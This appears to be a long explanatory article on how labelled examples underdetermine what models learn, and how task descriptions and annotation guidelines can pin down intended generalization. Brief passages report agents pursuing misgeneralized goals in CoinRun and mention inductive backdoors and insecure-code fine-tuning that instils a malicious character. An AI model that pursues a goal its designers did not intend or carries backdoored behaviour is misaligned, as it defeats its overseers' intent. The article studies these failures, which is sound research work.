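# Using task descriptions and annotator instructions to pin down intended generalization

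## Why labelled examples do not settle what a model learns

A task description states in ordinary language what a machine learning model should do with its inputs. Annotation guidelines, also called annotator instructions, are the written rules people follow when they label data for such a model, including rules for borderline cases. Researchers have given both kinds of text to language models and vision models for much the same reason: a model trained on labelled examples alone may learn something other than the task its designers had in mind. The intended generalization is the behaviour the designers want on new inputs as well as on the examples they happened to collect.

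To train a model on labelled examples, a designer collects inputs, pairs each with its correct label, and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the outputs match the labels. The labels record which answer is right but not why, so if two rules yield the same labels on every example, nothing in the data favours the intended one.

### Land birds, water birds and their backgrounds

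The Waterbirds image dataset has become a standard illustration. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) or land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, regardless of the scene. In the training set, however, 95% of waterbirds appear against a water background and 95% of landbirds against a land background.

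Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, refer to this version as Waterbirds-95% and set a harder one beside it, Waterbirds-100%, in which no training image breaks the pattern. The test images in both cases show each class equally often on land and on water. Class and background together make four groups:

| Group | Share of its class in training, 95% version | Share of its class in training, 100% version | Answer of a perfect bird classifier | Answer of a perfect background classifier |
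|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 95% | 100% | landbird | landbird |
| Landbird on water | 5% | none | landbird | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | none | waterbird | landbird |
| Waterbird on water | 95% | 100% | waterbird | waterbird |

A classifier that looks only at the background correctly labels 95% of the training images in Waterbirds and all of them in Waterbirds-100%. A classifier that recognizes birds also gets every training image in Waterbirds-100% right, so adding more images of the same kind would never distinguish the two. On the test images, the background classifier gets half the answers wrong.

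Underdetermination occurs when the available examples fit more than one task and so cannot show which was intended. In Waterbirds-100%, the background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. The training set is confounded, meaning that the intended feature and the spurious one always occur together. It therefore contains no disambiguating example, which is a labelled example on which the competing tasks give different answers, such as a gull in a bamboo forest with the label "waterbird".

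The same images and labels can serve as a training set for classifying birds or for classifying landscapes. Petryk and colleagues left the Waterbirds-100% training set and its labels unchanged, and relabelled only the validation and test sets so that the task became telling land scenes from water scenes. An ordinary image network trained on the unchanged set scored 86.75% on that task, averaged over the four groups.

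Waterbirds-95% does contain disambiguating examples, but few: of its 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land, and the percentages imply about 180 landbirds on water. Average accuracy barely registers such small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where the model does worst. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scored 97.3% on average after standard training and 60.0% on its worst group. (They weight the average by each group's share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of it, so a model could fail on 40% of them and lose only half a point.)

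The same network had labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It fitted these exceptions without learning the general rule. So even when a few training examples rule out classifying by background as the intended task, a model can still rely on the background.

The same construction works with text. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered a collection of restaurant reviews to keep only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that do not. The remaining 4,038 training examples fit "is this review favourable?" and "does it mention ambiance?" equally well, and the model learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance was mentioned.

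### Why a held-out test misses the problem

Designers usually check a model on held-out data, examples they set aside before training. If those examples come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same coincidences. The background classifier would get a perfect score on a held-out slice of Waterbirds-100%.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify both these pictures and held-out pictures of the same kind in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It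 learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the possible rules a model could learn as nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, some of those also pass a held-out test, and only some of the rules that pass still work when conditions change. The intended rule is in this innermost set, but an ordinary held-out test cannot distinguish it from the other rules that pass. Their examples include classifiers that recognize cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, in part by a metal token visible on the scan. Since hospitals differ in how common pneumonia is, this gave reasonably good predictions until the scans came from new hospitals. Bigger datasets do not remove such coincidences, and they conclude that "data alone rarely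 constrains a model sufficiently".

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much difference between predictors a held-out test can miss. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same error on held-out data, much as a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. Which predictor a designer gets then depends on choices that nobody made for that purpose, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random elements of training.

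Fifty copies of ResNet-50, trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet and differing only in their random seed, performed almost identically on held-out photographs. Their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large, and a copy's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the pixelated one.

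The copies' scores also all fell, to an average of 19.7%. That drop is much larger than the spread between copies, and the seed explains only the spread. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models with equal held-out scores can behave differently, but weaker evidence about how much of a failure in deployment comes from arbitrary choices rather than from something all the copies share.

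In a second experiment, closer to real use, D'Amour and colleagues tested ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models again differed only in the seed, and the test used a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more on the new camera's photographs than on the standard test set. Two of the models had almost the same calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) on all four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that seeds also cause significant variability in language models on standard language benchmarks, both in overall scores and in the answers to individual questions.

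D'Amour and colleagues treat a related failure separately. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous, and one diagnostic network relied heavily on the ink. The ink may carry information that the picture of the lesion does not, in which case the predictor with the best held-out score has to use it. Here the data favour the spurious feature, whereas in Waterbirds-100% they favour neither feature. A designer who got the diagnostic model to ignore the ink would therefore lower its held-out score.

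### What breaks the tie

When the labelled examples fit more than one rule, a model's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into its design and training, determines which one it learns. The model that sorted stars and moons by position was a simple fully connected network. A convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have taken that shortcut.

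In current models, much of the bias comes from earlier training. Pretraining is a long first stage on a large, general collection of data, in which a language model mostly learns to predict missing or following words in text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on data for a particular purpose, sometimes only a few hundred labelled examples. A language model can also pick up a task from in-context examples, which a user writes into the prompt (the text the model receives as input) before the new case. These examples affect only the output that follows and do not change the model's parameters. Pretraining makes some features easier to use than others. It may favour the intended feature, but fine-tuning sets and prompts can still be confounded, just as Waterbirds-100% is.

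Recent work on language models has found confounds that few people would think to look for. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that a model can learn an association between a sentence pattern and a subject area instead of learning the task. To distinguish the two, the researchers reworded the prompts, sometimes into nonsense. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* describes models fine-tuned on a tiny set of bird names that were used in the 19th century but not today. The models then behaved as if it were the 19th century, even on unrelated questions. The training data fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone of that period would".

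*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same structure in a dataset of insecure code. Every example involves both the surface task of writing code and a malicious character, so the two are statistically indistinguishable in the data, and fine-tuning can strengthen both.

### Goal misgeneralization

When a model acts rather than classifies, the same problem can lead it to learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring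 the coin.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. It differs from specification gaming, in which the system exploits a flaw in the designers' statement of the goal. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but during training an agent could earn it equally well by getting the coin or by going right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts game levels into distinguishing ones, where the intended goal and the unintended one call for different behaviour, and non-distinguishing ones. In two of the paper's games, agents trained with every method earned high rewards on the non-distinguishing levels, whichever goal they had learned.

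Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained on CoinRun went for the coin far more often when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. Adding such disambiguating examples requires someone to notice first which two goals coincide. In another of their games, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training levels did not distinguish the two.

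Language models can also infer an unintended rule from examples in a prompt. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Gopher, a language model that DeepMind announced in 2021, received ten worked examples of simple arithmetic with unknowns. Each example had two unknowns, and the model asked for their values before giving the result. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked the user a question first, such as "What's 6?". The examples fit both "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something before answering". The prompt also included an instruction that covered expressions with zero or more unknowns, which should have settled which rule was intended, but Gopher did not act on it.

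### Unclear tasks and unclear inputs

A task can be ambiguous even when its input is clear. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the opposite case, in which the task is to decide whose phone it is in the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The task is clear, but the sentence does not contain the answer. For an ambiguous task, suppose "The duck is in the canyon" has the label X. The sentence clearly mentions an animal and an outdoor place, but the example does not show which of them the label is based on.

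An unclear input can be resolved with more information about that input, such as the sentence before it. Resolving an unclear task takes information about the rule, which further examples supply only if the competing features predict different labels for them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a way to use very few such examples. It trains several classifiers that all fit the confounded data but disagree on unlabelled images, then uses a small number of labelled images to choose among them. This still requires images in which the correlation does not hold, and someone to label them.

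Text is the other possible source, and designers often have it already. Class names are the shortest kind. In the original Waterbirds data, the name "waterbird" at least indicates that birds matter, which a label of 0 or 1 would not. A task description can name the deciding feature or exclude a spurious one. For example, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses a prompt for Waterbirds pictures that asks for the type of bird and adds "Ignore the background for your answer." Annotation guidelines cover cases that a name leaves open. Kingfishers live by the water and appear in the photographs used to build Waterbirds, but they count as landbirds under the rule of Sagawa and colleagues because they are neither seabirds nor waterfowl. Nobody could work that out from the word "waterbird". Designers can also write general instructions for many tasks,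 or explain the label of a single example, such as "this is a waterbird because it is a gull, whatever is behind it."

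## How a description can pick out one task among several

A designer who adds "Ignore the background for your answer" to a prompt about Waterbirds wants the sentence to do what the labels could not, which is to favour birds over scenery. Whether it does so depends on four premises:

1. The text separates the intended task from its rivals.
2. The model understands the text.
3. The model's behaviour depends on the text.
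4. That dependence holds on new kinds of input.

A description fails to separate two tasks when both satisfy it. "Sort these wildlife pictures into two groups" fits sorting by bird and sorting by scenery about equally well. A description that rules out one unintended task can still allow another. If the waterbirds in a training set happened to be paler than the landbirds, a model told to ignore the background could do so and still sort by colour. Writers can rule out only the alternatives they have thought of. A simple check is to give the description to someone who has not seen the labels, show them a gull in a bamboo forest, and see whether they know what to answer.

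Understanding here means only that the model connects the words to the features the writer had in mind. If "waterbird" appeared in a model's training data mainly in captions to pictures of lakes, the model might connect the word to water, and then even a clear description would point it to the wrong feature. A researcher can test this by asking the model about the rule itself, for instance whether a gull on a lawn counts as a waterbird.

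A model can answer that question correctly and still label the gull based on the lawn. Fine-tuning can produce this result because, when the same sentence accompanies every example in a confounded training set, a model that ignores the sentence fits the labels just as well as one that follows it. The direct test is to replace the sentence with one that names the rival task, keep the pictures the same, and count how many answers change.

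Even if many answers change, the sentence might control the model's behaviour only on photographs like those in training, not on drawings or night-vision footage. A researcher has to repeat the swap on each new kind of input to find out.

In each of these failures the model labels the gull on land a landbird, so the output doesn't show which failure occurred. A correct answer is also hard to interpret, because pretraining may have led the model to classify by the bird rather than the background even without the description. An experiment on task descriptions therefore needs a comparison in which the same model does the task without the description.

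### The argument in probabilities

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the argument more exact:

p(task | examples, text) ∝ p(examples | task) × p(text | task) × p(task)

The left side is the probability that a task is the intended one, given the examples and the text. The last factor, p(task), is the prior, which is how strongly the learner favours that task before it sees any evidence. In a neural network, the inductive bias acts as the prior. The other two factors are likelihoods. One is the probability of the observed labels if that task were the intended one, and the other is the probability that someone who wanted that task would write that text. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products for all the candidate tasks must be rescaled to add up to one.

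Suppose a learner considers only two tasks for the Waterbirds pictures, "bird" and "background", and initially assigns them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. These numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Likelihood under "bird" | Likelihood under "background" | Resulting probability of "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.30 |
| Confounded examples, any number | the same | the same | 0.30 |
| "Name the kind of bird, wherever it is standing" | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
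| "Sort these wildlife pictures into two groups" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| One waterbird on land with the label "waterbird", when 5% of labels are wrong | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

For the clear sentence, the products are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for "bird" and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for "background", so the probability of "bird" is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or about 0.89. No exact sentence has a 90% chance of being the one a designer writes, but likelihoods of 0.0009 and 0.00005 would give the same result, because only the ratio between them matters. That ratio is 18 for the clear sentence and 19 for the single disambiguating example, so the two shift the probabilities by about the same amount.

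The vague sentence favours the right task, but with a ratio of only 1.25. The ratio has to exceed 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, to make "bird" the more probable task, so a learner that picks the more probable task would still sort by background. The lower the right task's prior probability, the clearer the sentence has to be. If the learner had started with a probability of 0.01 for "bird", the clear sentence would have raised it only to 0.15.

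The first three premises concern the likelihoods in the formula. When the text does not separate the tasks, the ratio is close to 1. When a model misunderstands the text, it works with the wrong likelihoods. If behaviour does not depend on the text, the second likelihood is missing, as it is in an ordinary image classifier, which takes no text input. The fourth premise lies mostly outside the formula. A high probability for "bird" helps with a new kind of picture only if the model's rule for "bird" still works on it.

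The formula also describes an ideal learner, and trained networks can fall well short of it. If each waterbird on land in Waterbirds-95% multiplied the odds by 19, those few pictures would be far more than enough to show that the task is to classify the bird rather than the background. Yet the ResNet-50 that had fitted them all still relied on the background. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the text and examples are independent given the task. Someone who wrote the description by looking through the training pictures might note that waterbirds live by the water, and the text would then repeat the correlation between bird and background that it was supposed to rule out.

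In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built a learner that computes this product. It plays simple video games made of coloured squares, whose rules the player has to discover. Each candidate "task" is a full set of rules written as a short program. To score a candidate against experience, the learner replays its own moves under those rules and counts how often they produce the events it saw. To score it against advice from an earlier player, the learner gives the rules to a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, and takes the probability that the model would write exactly that advice. For example, someone who believes that yellow is deadly is more likely to write "Avoid yellow at all cost!"

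This learner has to search for the right task rather than choose between two. With five kinds of object, there are more than 10^20 possible sets of rules, and it considers only 20 at a time. It therefore uses advice to suggest rules to try as well as to score them. When Colas and colleagues let it use advice only for scoring, it did worse, though still better than with experience alone. When it used advice in both ways, advice written by human players cut its median number of attempts from 2.5 to 1.25. Such advice also cut the median for people from 4 to 2.25.

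The premises did not hold for the advice that helped less. In one game, players often left out important mechanics they had discovered, so their messages could not distinguish the real rules from other possible rules. The learner also had difficulty using analogies such as "orange is like terminator". It improved more with advice from another copy of itself, even when that copy worked from a human player's own games, so the difference came from how the advice was written rather than what the writer knew.

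About 11% of the human messages contained errors. The formula as written doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the writer's beliefs about the task are correct. One person and one run of the learner got a false warning that green blocks were dangerous. Both avoided green for the first three episodes, while other players touched it about five times. The false warning did more damage than a wrong label in a fixed dataset would, because it kept the players from the experience that would have corrected it.

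Colas and colleagues also let Llama-3.1-70B play the games directly, with the advice in its prompt. It did not learn significantly better with the advice than without it, and solved the first level in only three of the ten games. Yet the other learner had benefited from the advice by using the same model's probabilities. This suggests that a model can hold the information needed to interpret a text without acting on it. The evidence is limited because this 2024 model played badly with or without advice and may have lacked the skill to use it.

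### What to do and what is valued

Two texts can call for the same behaviour in one case but differ in how much they determine about other cases. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which name an action to take, from descriptions, which give information about what is valuable. "Pick the spotted red mushroom" is an instruction, and "blue mushrooms are bad" is a description. This sense of "description" is narrower than a task description, which can contain both. A labelled example is close to an instruction because it gives the right output for one input, while "ignore the background" is closer to a description.

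Their setting is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which an agent repeatedly sees some options, picks one and receives a reward, and its choice does not affect which options come next. The options are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three surface patterns. Each feature has a value, and a mushroom's reward is the sum of its features' values. The agent sees a patch of three different mushrooms at a time, so there are 84 possible patches. A speaker who knows the values and can see the current patch sends one message.

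A literal listener takes the message at face value. Given an instruction, it picks the named mushroom if the patch contains one and otherwise picks at random. Given a description, it rules out every set of values that conflicts with the message, averages over the rest, and tends to choose the mushroom with the highest expected reward. The spotted red mushroom appears in 28 of the 84 patches, so an instruction to pick it leaves this listener choosing at random in the other two thirds. The description helps in all 63 patches that contain both blue and non-blue mushrooms.

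How much this matters depends on how long the agent will act without another message. Sumers and colleagues call the number of choices it will make the horizon, H, and write the usefulness of a message as

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

where U_present is the reward the listener can expect in the current patch and U_future is its expected reward in an unknown one. When H is 1, only the current patch counts. When H is 4, unknown patches carry three quarters of the weight. In simulations, instructions did better at short horizons and descriptions at longer ones. With a long enough horizon, the best message in one example was about green mushrooms, although the colour made no difference in the patch in front of the agent.

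A pragmatic listener goes further and asks why the speaker chose that message. It considers each possible set of values w and each horizon H, works out how probable the message u would be from a speaker who had them in mind, and adds up the results:

p(w | u, patch) ∝ Σ over H of p(u | w, patch, H) × p(H) × p(w)

This is the same product as before without the examples. The listener can also learn from the kind of message the speaker chose. Speakers with a short horizon prefer instructions, so an instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking mainly of the current patch, and the listener should not generalize too far from it.

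To see whether people talk this way, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people to act as mushroom guides and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, choosing one message for each from drop-down menus, which gave 2,772 messages in all. Every tourist was about to visit one patch that the guide could see and zero, one or three that the guide could not. Of the 99 guides, 96 used both instructions and descriptions. They mostly gave instructions when the tourist had a single patch to visit and descriptions when there were more.

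With these messages, the literal listener's expected reward in an unknown patch was 0.79. The pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon had an expected reward of 0.94, slightly more than the 0.93 of one that was given it. Two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon got 0.83 and 0.91. Most of the gain from pragmatic reading came from instructions, whose literal meaning leaves the most unsaid. In theory, a speaker who cares only about reward should sometimes exaggerate how good a feature is, but the human guides regularly chose the true value.

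Both sides understood the language from the start because the menus fixed what every message meant. The experiment is therefore evidence about which kind of text carries over to new cases, but it does not show whether a model can interpret free text well enough to benefit from it.

AI companies have begun to reason along similar lines. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles for its Claude models with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants, arguing that models need to apply broad principles in new situations. It kept fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases because these make behaviour more predictable and easier to test. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organizes its guidance around values for a similar reason, which is that models need judgement in situations their instructions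 do not address. Both companies are explaining their design choices, not reporting experiments that compare the two kinds of text.

### Imitative generalization

All of this requires somebody to write the text, which nobody can do for some tasks because the relevant patterns lie in a dataset too large or complicated for a person to study. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a way to find the text from the data and called it "learning the prior". *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version.

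Her example is a collection of dog photographs, D, labeled by breed, in which all the huskies are on snow. A second collection, D′, is unlabeled and includes some huskies on grass. The people available to label D′ know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. Two rules fit D: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky". A neural network may be no more likely to learn the first rule than the second, but almost any person would choose the first.

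Imitative generalization uses that preference. It searches for a piece of text z, a set of instructions for labelling the pictures, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

log p_human(z) + Σ over (x, y) in D of log p_human(y | x, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions in themselves. The second adds up, over every picture x in D, how probable the known label y seems to a person who looks at the picture and takes z as given. Together they are Bayes' rule again, in logarithms, except that each candidate text is now a candidate task and the labelled examples are the evidence, whereas in the Waterbirds calculation a sentence was evidence about the task.

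People could not score every candidate that a search would try, so the method proceeds in stages:

1. People judge a sample of candidate instructions and of labels under those instructions, usually by comparing two at a time. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.
2. A search uses the imitations to look for the best z. As it reaches new candidates, people supply fresh judgements and the models train on them.
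3. People read the winning z and use it to label a sample of the pictures in D′.
4. A final model learns from those labels and handles the rest of D′.

In stage 3, people generalize from snow to grass. They are better placed than the model to understand the text and apply it to new inputs. The final model only has to imitate them on more pictures of the same kind, which ordinary training does well.

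However, human plausibility enters the sum only once, while every example adds another term. Plausibility therefore works well for choosing between instructions that fit D equally well, but it matters less when one fits better. Suppose people find the wolf-like dog 10,000 times as plausible as the white pixels, but the white-pixel rule makes each known label 1% more probable. After about 930 examples, the white-pixel rule has the higher total. A spurious feature could be selected this way if it predicts the labels better than the intended one, as the ink marks around skin lesions may have done.

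Barnes concedes that the dog example is unrealistic, because in practice the labellers would get a guide to the breeds or work one out from D. The method is for cases where the link between pictures and labels is too complicated for that, and the main difficulty in those cases is the text itself. A z that contained everything a vision model knows about images might be far too long for anyone to read. It would also be hard to find, because a search over long strings of text has no gradient to guide it, whereas neural network training uses one to determine how to adjust each parameter. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words at a reasonable length. People recognize breeds more easily from pictures than from explanations, and instructions about how proteins fold might mean little to a human reader.

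One proposed remedy is for AI systems to find the relevant parts of a long z and show them to the person. Another is to let z be a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A person could then run the network and rely on the notes, without following every calculation. But a note that called the snow detector a husky detector would fit D as well as a correct one. People would have to notice from the network's structure that the note was implausible, for instance because ears and fur had no effect on the "husky" output. Barnes describes imitative generalization as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

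## Task descriptions in a language model's prompt

Language model users usually write the task description themselves at the top of the prompt, and sometimes add a few labelled examples below it. Researchers measure the description's effect by choosing examples that fit two tasks, so that only the description indicates which one is intended. Standard language benchmarks are less useful for this because models can do well on familiar tasks even when the instruction is irrelevant or misleading.

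### AmbiBench

Tamkin and colleagues built a benchmark called AmbiBench from simple template sentences. Each sentence has two features, and either could determine its label, X or Y. The six features come in three pairs:

- whether the subject is a person or an animal, and whether the place is indoors or outdoors
- whether the sentence mentions a religious or a secular leader, and whether its pronoun is "he" or "she"
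- whether the sentence contains a proper noun, and whether it contains a negation

To test the effect of instructions, each prompt gave the model two labelled examples, such as "The hawk is in the canyon" with the label X and "The director is in the museum" with the label Y. The model then had to label a sentence like "The hiker is in the meadow". The examples fit both "X means an animal" and "X means outdoors", so the hiker sentence would be Y under the first rule and X under the second. Informative instructions named the feature that determined the label, while redacted instructions replaced it with the words "category withheld".

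Each model answered 720 prompts with each kind of instruction. Tamkin and colleagues also recruited 84 people, who answered one prompt each. The human scores are rough because only about seven people saw each combination of feature and instruction.

With the redacted instruction, people and many of the models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The exception was negation, where people made no mistakes even though the instruction didn't mention it. With the informative instruction, people had perfect scores on five of the six features. The only models that came close were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, OpenAI's largest models with further training on human feedback, such as example answers and ratings. Davinci, which had 175 billion parameters but lacked this training, did poorly, and so did smaller models that had it.

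Enough examples can also identify the task. In a second experiment, people and models labelled 20 sentences in a row with the instruction still redacted, and saw the correct answer after each. The two features varied independently, so each sentence after the first had an even chance of separating the two rules. Both rules would still fit after five examples only one time in 16, and after eight only one time in 128.

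Tamkin and colleagues compared the results with a Bayesian oracle, an ideal learner that guesses until the examples rule out one feature and then makes no mistakes. All the models fell well short of it. Text-davinci-002 did better than the 96 human participants, though people may have got tired over 20 similar sentences. Tamkin and colleagues also asked the two best models to name the withheld category after all 20 examples. The models sometimes could for religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other four features, so a user could not have found out which task the model was doing just by asking it.

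In a third experiment, Tamkin and colleagues examined why training on human feedback might help. Some of the feedback data combined instructions with examples, and some of those prompts may have been ambiguous. They therefore fine-tuned the plain davinci model on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. They did this three times, holding out a different pair each time. In every case, davinci matched text-davinci-002 on the unseen tasks, and it seemed to do better over the first eight examples.

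Fine-tuning on control prompts, in which only one feature varied, brought no improvement. Practice with the format was therefore not enough, and the model had to see cases where two features competed. However, all six tasks use similar templates, so the result shows transfer to new features but provides little evidence of transfer to new kinds of task.

Tamkin and colleagues also tried a more practical case, in which text-davinci-002 wrote commands to create online storage for a company's employees. Both examples in the prompt paired a Japanese name with a data centre in Japan. For new names, the model sometimes chose a different location, and it did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same national origin as the new name almost eliminated the problem for that group.

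Later models also depend on which examples they get. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, a 2026 study of models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, accuracy was consistently higher with examples that identified one rule than with the same number of ambiguous examples, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a model that had to pick the even number from a list. When the even number always came first in the examples, the model never picked it in test lists where it came later. With examples that distinguished picking the even number from picking the first number, the model was right 94% of the time.

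### How far an instruction can change a preference

It is harder to steer a model with an instruction when the model already tends to use the other feature. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured such tendencies in two versions of GPT-3, davinci and text-davinci-002. The second had also had instruction tuning (further training on many tasks, each stated as a written instruction). They gave the models 16 examples that fit two rules. In one prompt, for instance, all the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones were about restaurants. They then tested the models on 1,200 cases where the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

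Davinci and text-davinci-002 were both much more likely to use sentiment than features such as topic, length or punctuation. They differed on tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Davinci tended to use shallow features, such as whether the two texts shared words, while text-davinci-002 tended to do the task the dataset's creators had intended.

Si and colleagues then changed the prompts to favour one feature. The "standard" feature in the table is the one the dataset was built for, and the "alternative" is the competing feature. The first row gives the percentage of answers that followed the intended feature with the original prompts, and the other rows give the change from that figure in percentage points. The averages for the standard feature leave out sentiment, which the models already preferred.

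| Prompt | Davinci, standard feature intended | Text-davinci-002, standard feature intended | Davinci, alternative intended | Text-davinci-002, alternative intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words that fit the feature | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction naming the feature | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanation after each example | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
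| Disambiguating examples in half the prompt | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on davinci. They helped text-davinci-002 a good deal, but when the alternative feature was the intended one, they only raised its average score to 54.7%. The instructions removed the model's preference for the wrong feature but did not create a strong preference for the right one.

The effect of instructions also varied widely around the average, depending on the feature. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, an instruction to distinguish government texts from fiction raised text-davinci-002's score from 28.7% to 70.7%. An instruction about overlapping words lowered its score on that feature from 39.2% to 35.4%. Eight disambiguating examples were also not enough to make the model reliably use the intended feature, although an ideal learner would have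 needed very few.

### How many examples a description is worth

Descriptions and examples both carry information about the task, so we can measure how many examples a description is worth. Le Scao and Rush (2021) did this for fine-tuning in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, using RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. The usual way to make such a model classify text is to add a new output layer, called a head, which starts with no information about what the classes mean. The alternative is to put a prompt around each input and train the model to fill a blank with a word such as "Yes" or "No".

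Le Scao and Rush trained both kinds of classifier on larger and larger samples, then measured how many more examples the head needed to match the prompted classifier's accuracy. On average, the head needed about 3,500 more on MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 more on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompted classifier needed about 420 more examples than the head.

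These figures include more than the value of describing the task. When Le Scao and Rush replaced the answer words with random first names, the prompt was still worth 3,355 examples on MNLI. Meaningful answer words added only 150 ± 252. Changing the prompt's wording usually mattered less than changing the random seed. Much of the gain on MNLI may therefore have come from putting the task into the fill-in-the-blank form used in pretraining. On two smaller datasets, though, meaningful answer words accounted for most or all of the advantage.

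*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) calculates how much a description should help an ideal learner and compares current models with that standard. In the paper's mathematical setting, a task is a set of d unknown numbers, and each example gives noisy information about them. A description gives a guess at the numbers. The description's specificity, c, is the inverse of the variance of the guess's error, so a more precise guess has a higher c.

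With only the description, the learner's expected error is d/c. With t examples and no description, it is d/(t − d − 1), provided that the learner knew almost nothing beforehand. The two errors are equal when

t = c + d + 1

With five unknown numbers and a specificity of 100, the description is worth about 106 examples.

This assumes that the description certainly describes the right task. If there is a 10% chance that it belongs to another task, its value before any examples drops from 106 to 4.7, and making it more specific hardly helps. That value is capped at roughly p²d, where p is the probability that the description applies. Examples can restore much of this loss because they show whether the description fits. After 100 examples, the same description is worth 83.5 more. An instruction that may be out of date should therefore come with examples, however detailed it is.

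Nguyen and colleagues gave language models a few numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 and asked for the next one. They scored each answer by its distance from the true mean. A sentence added to the prompt gave an estimate of the mean and the estimate's standard deviation. When that standard deviation was 10, the sentence contained as much information as 36 numbers drawn from the distribution, since (60/10)² = 36. A Bayesian predictor gained the equivalent of 34.6 numbers from it.

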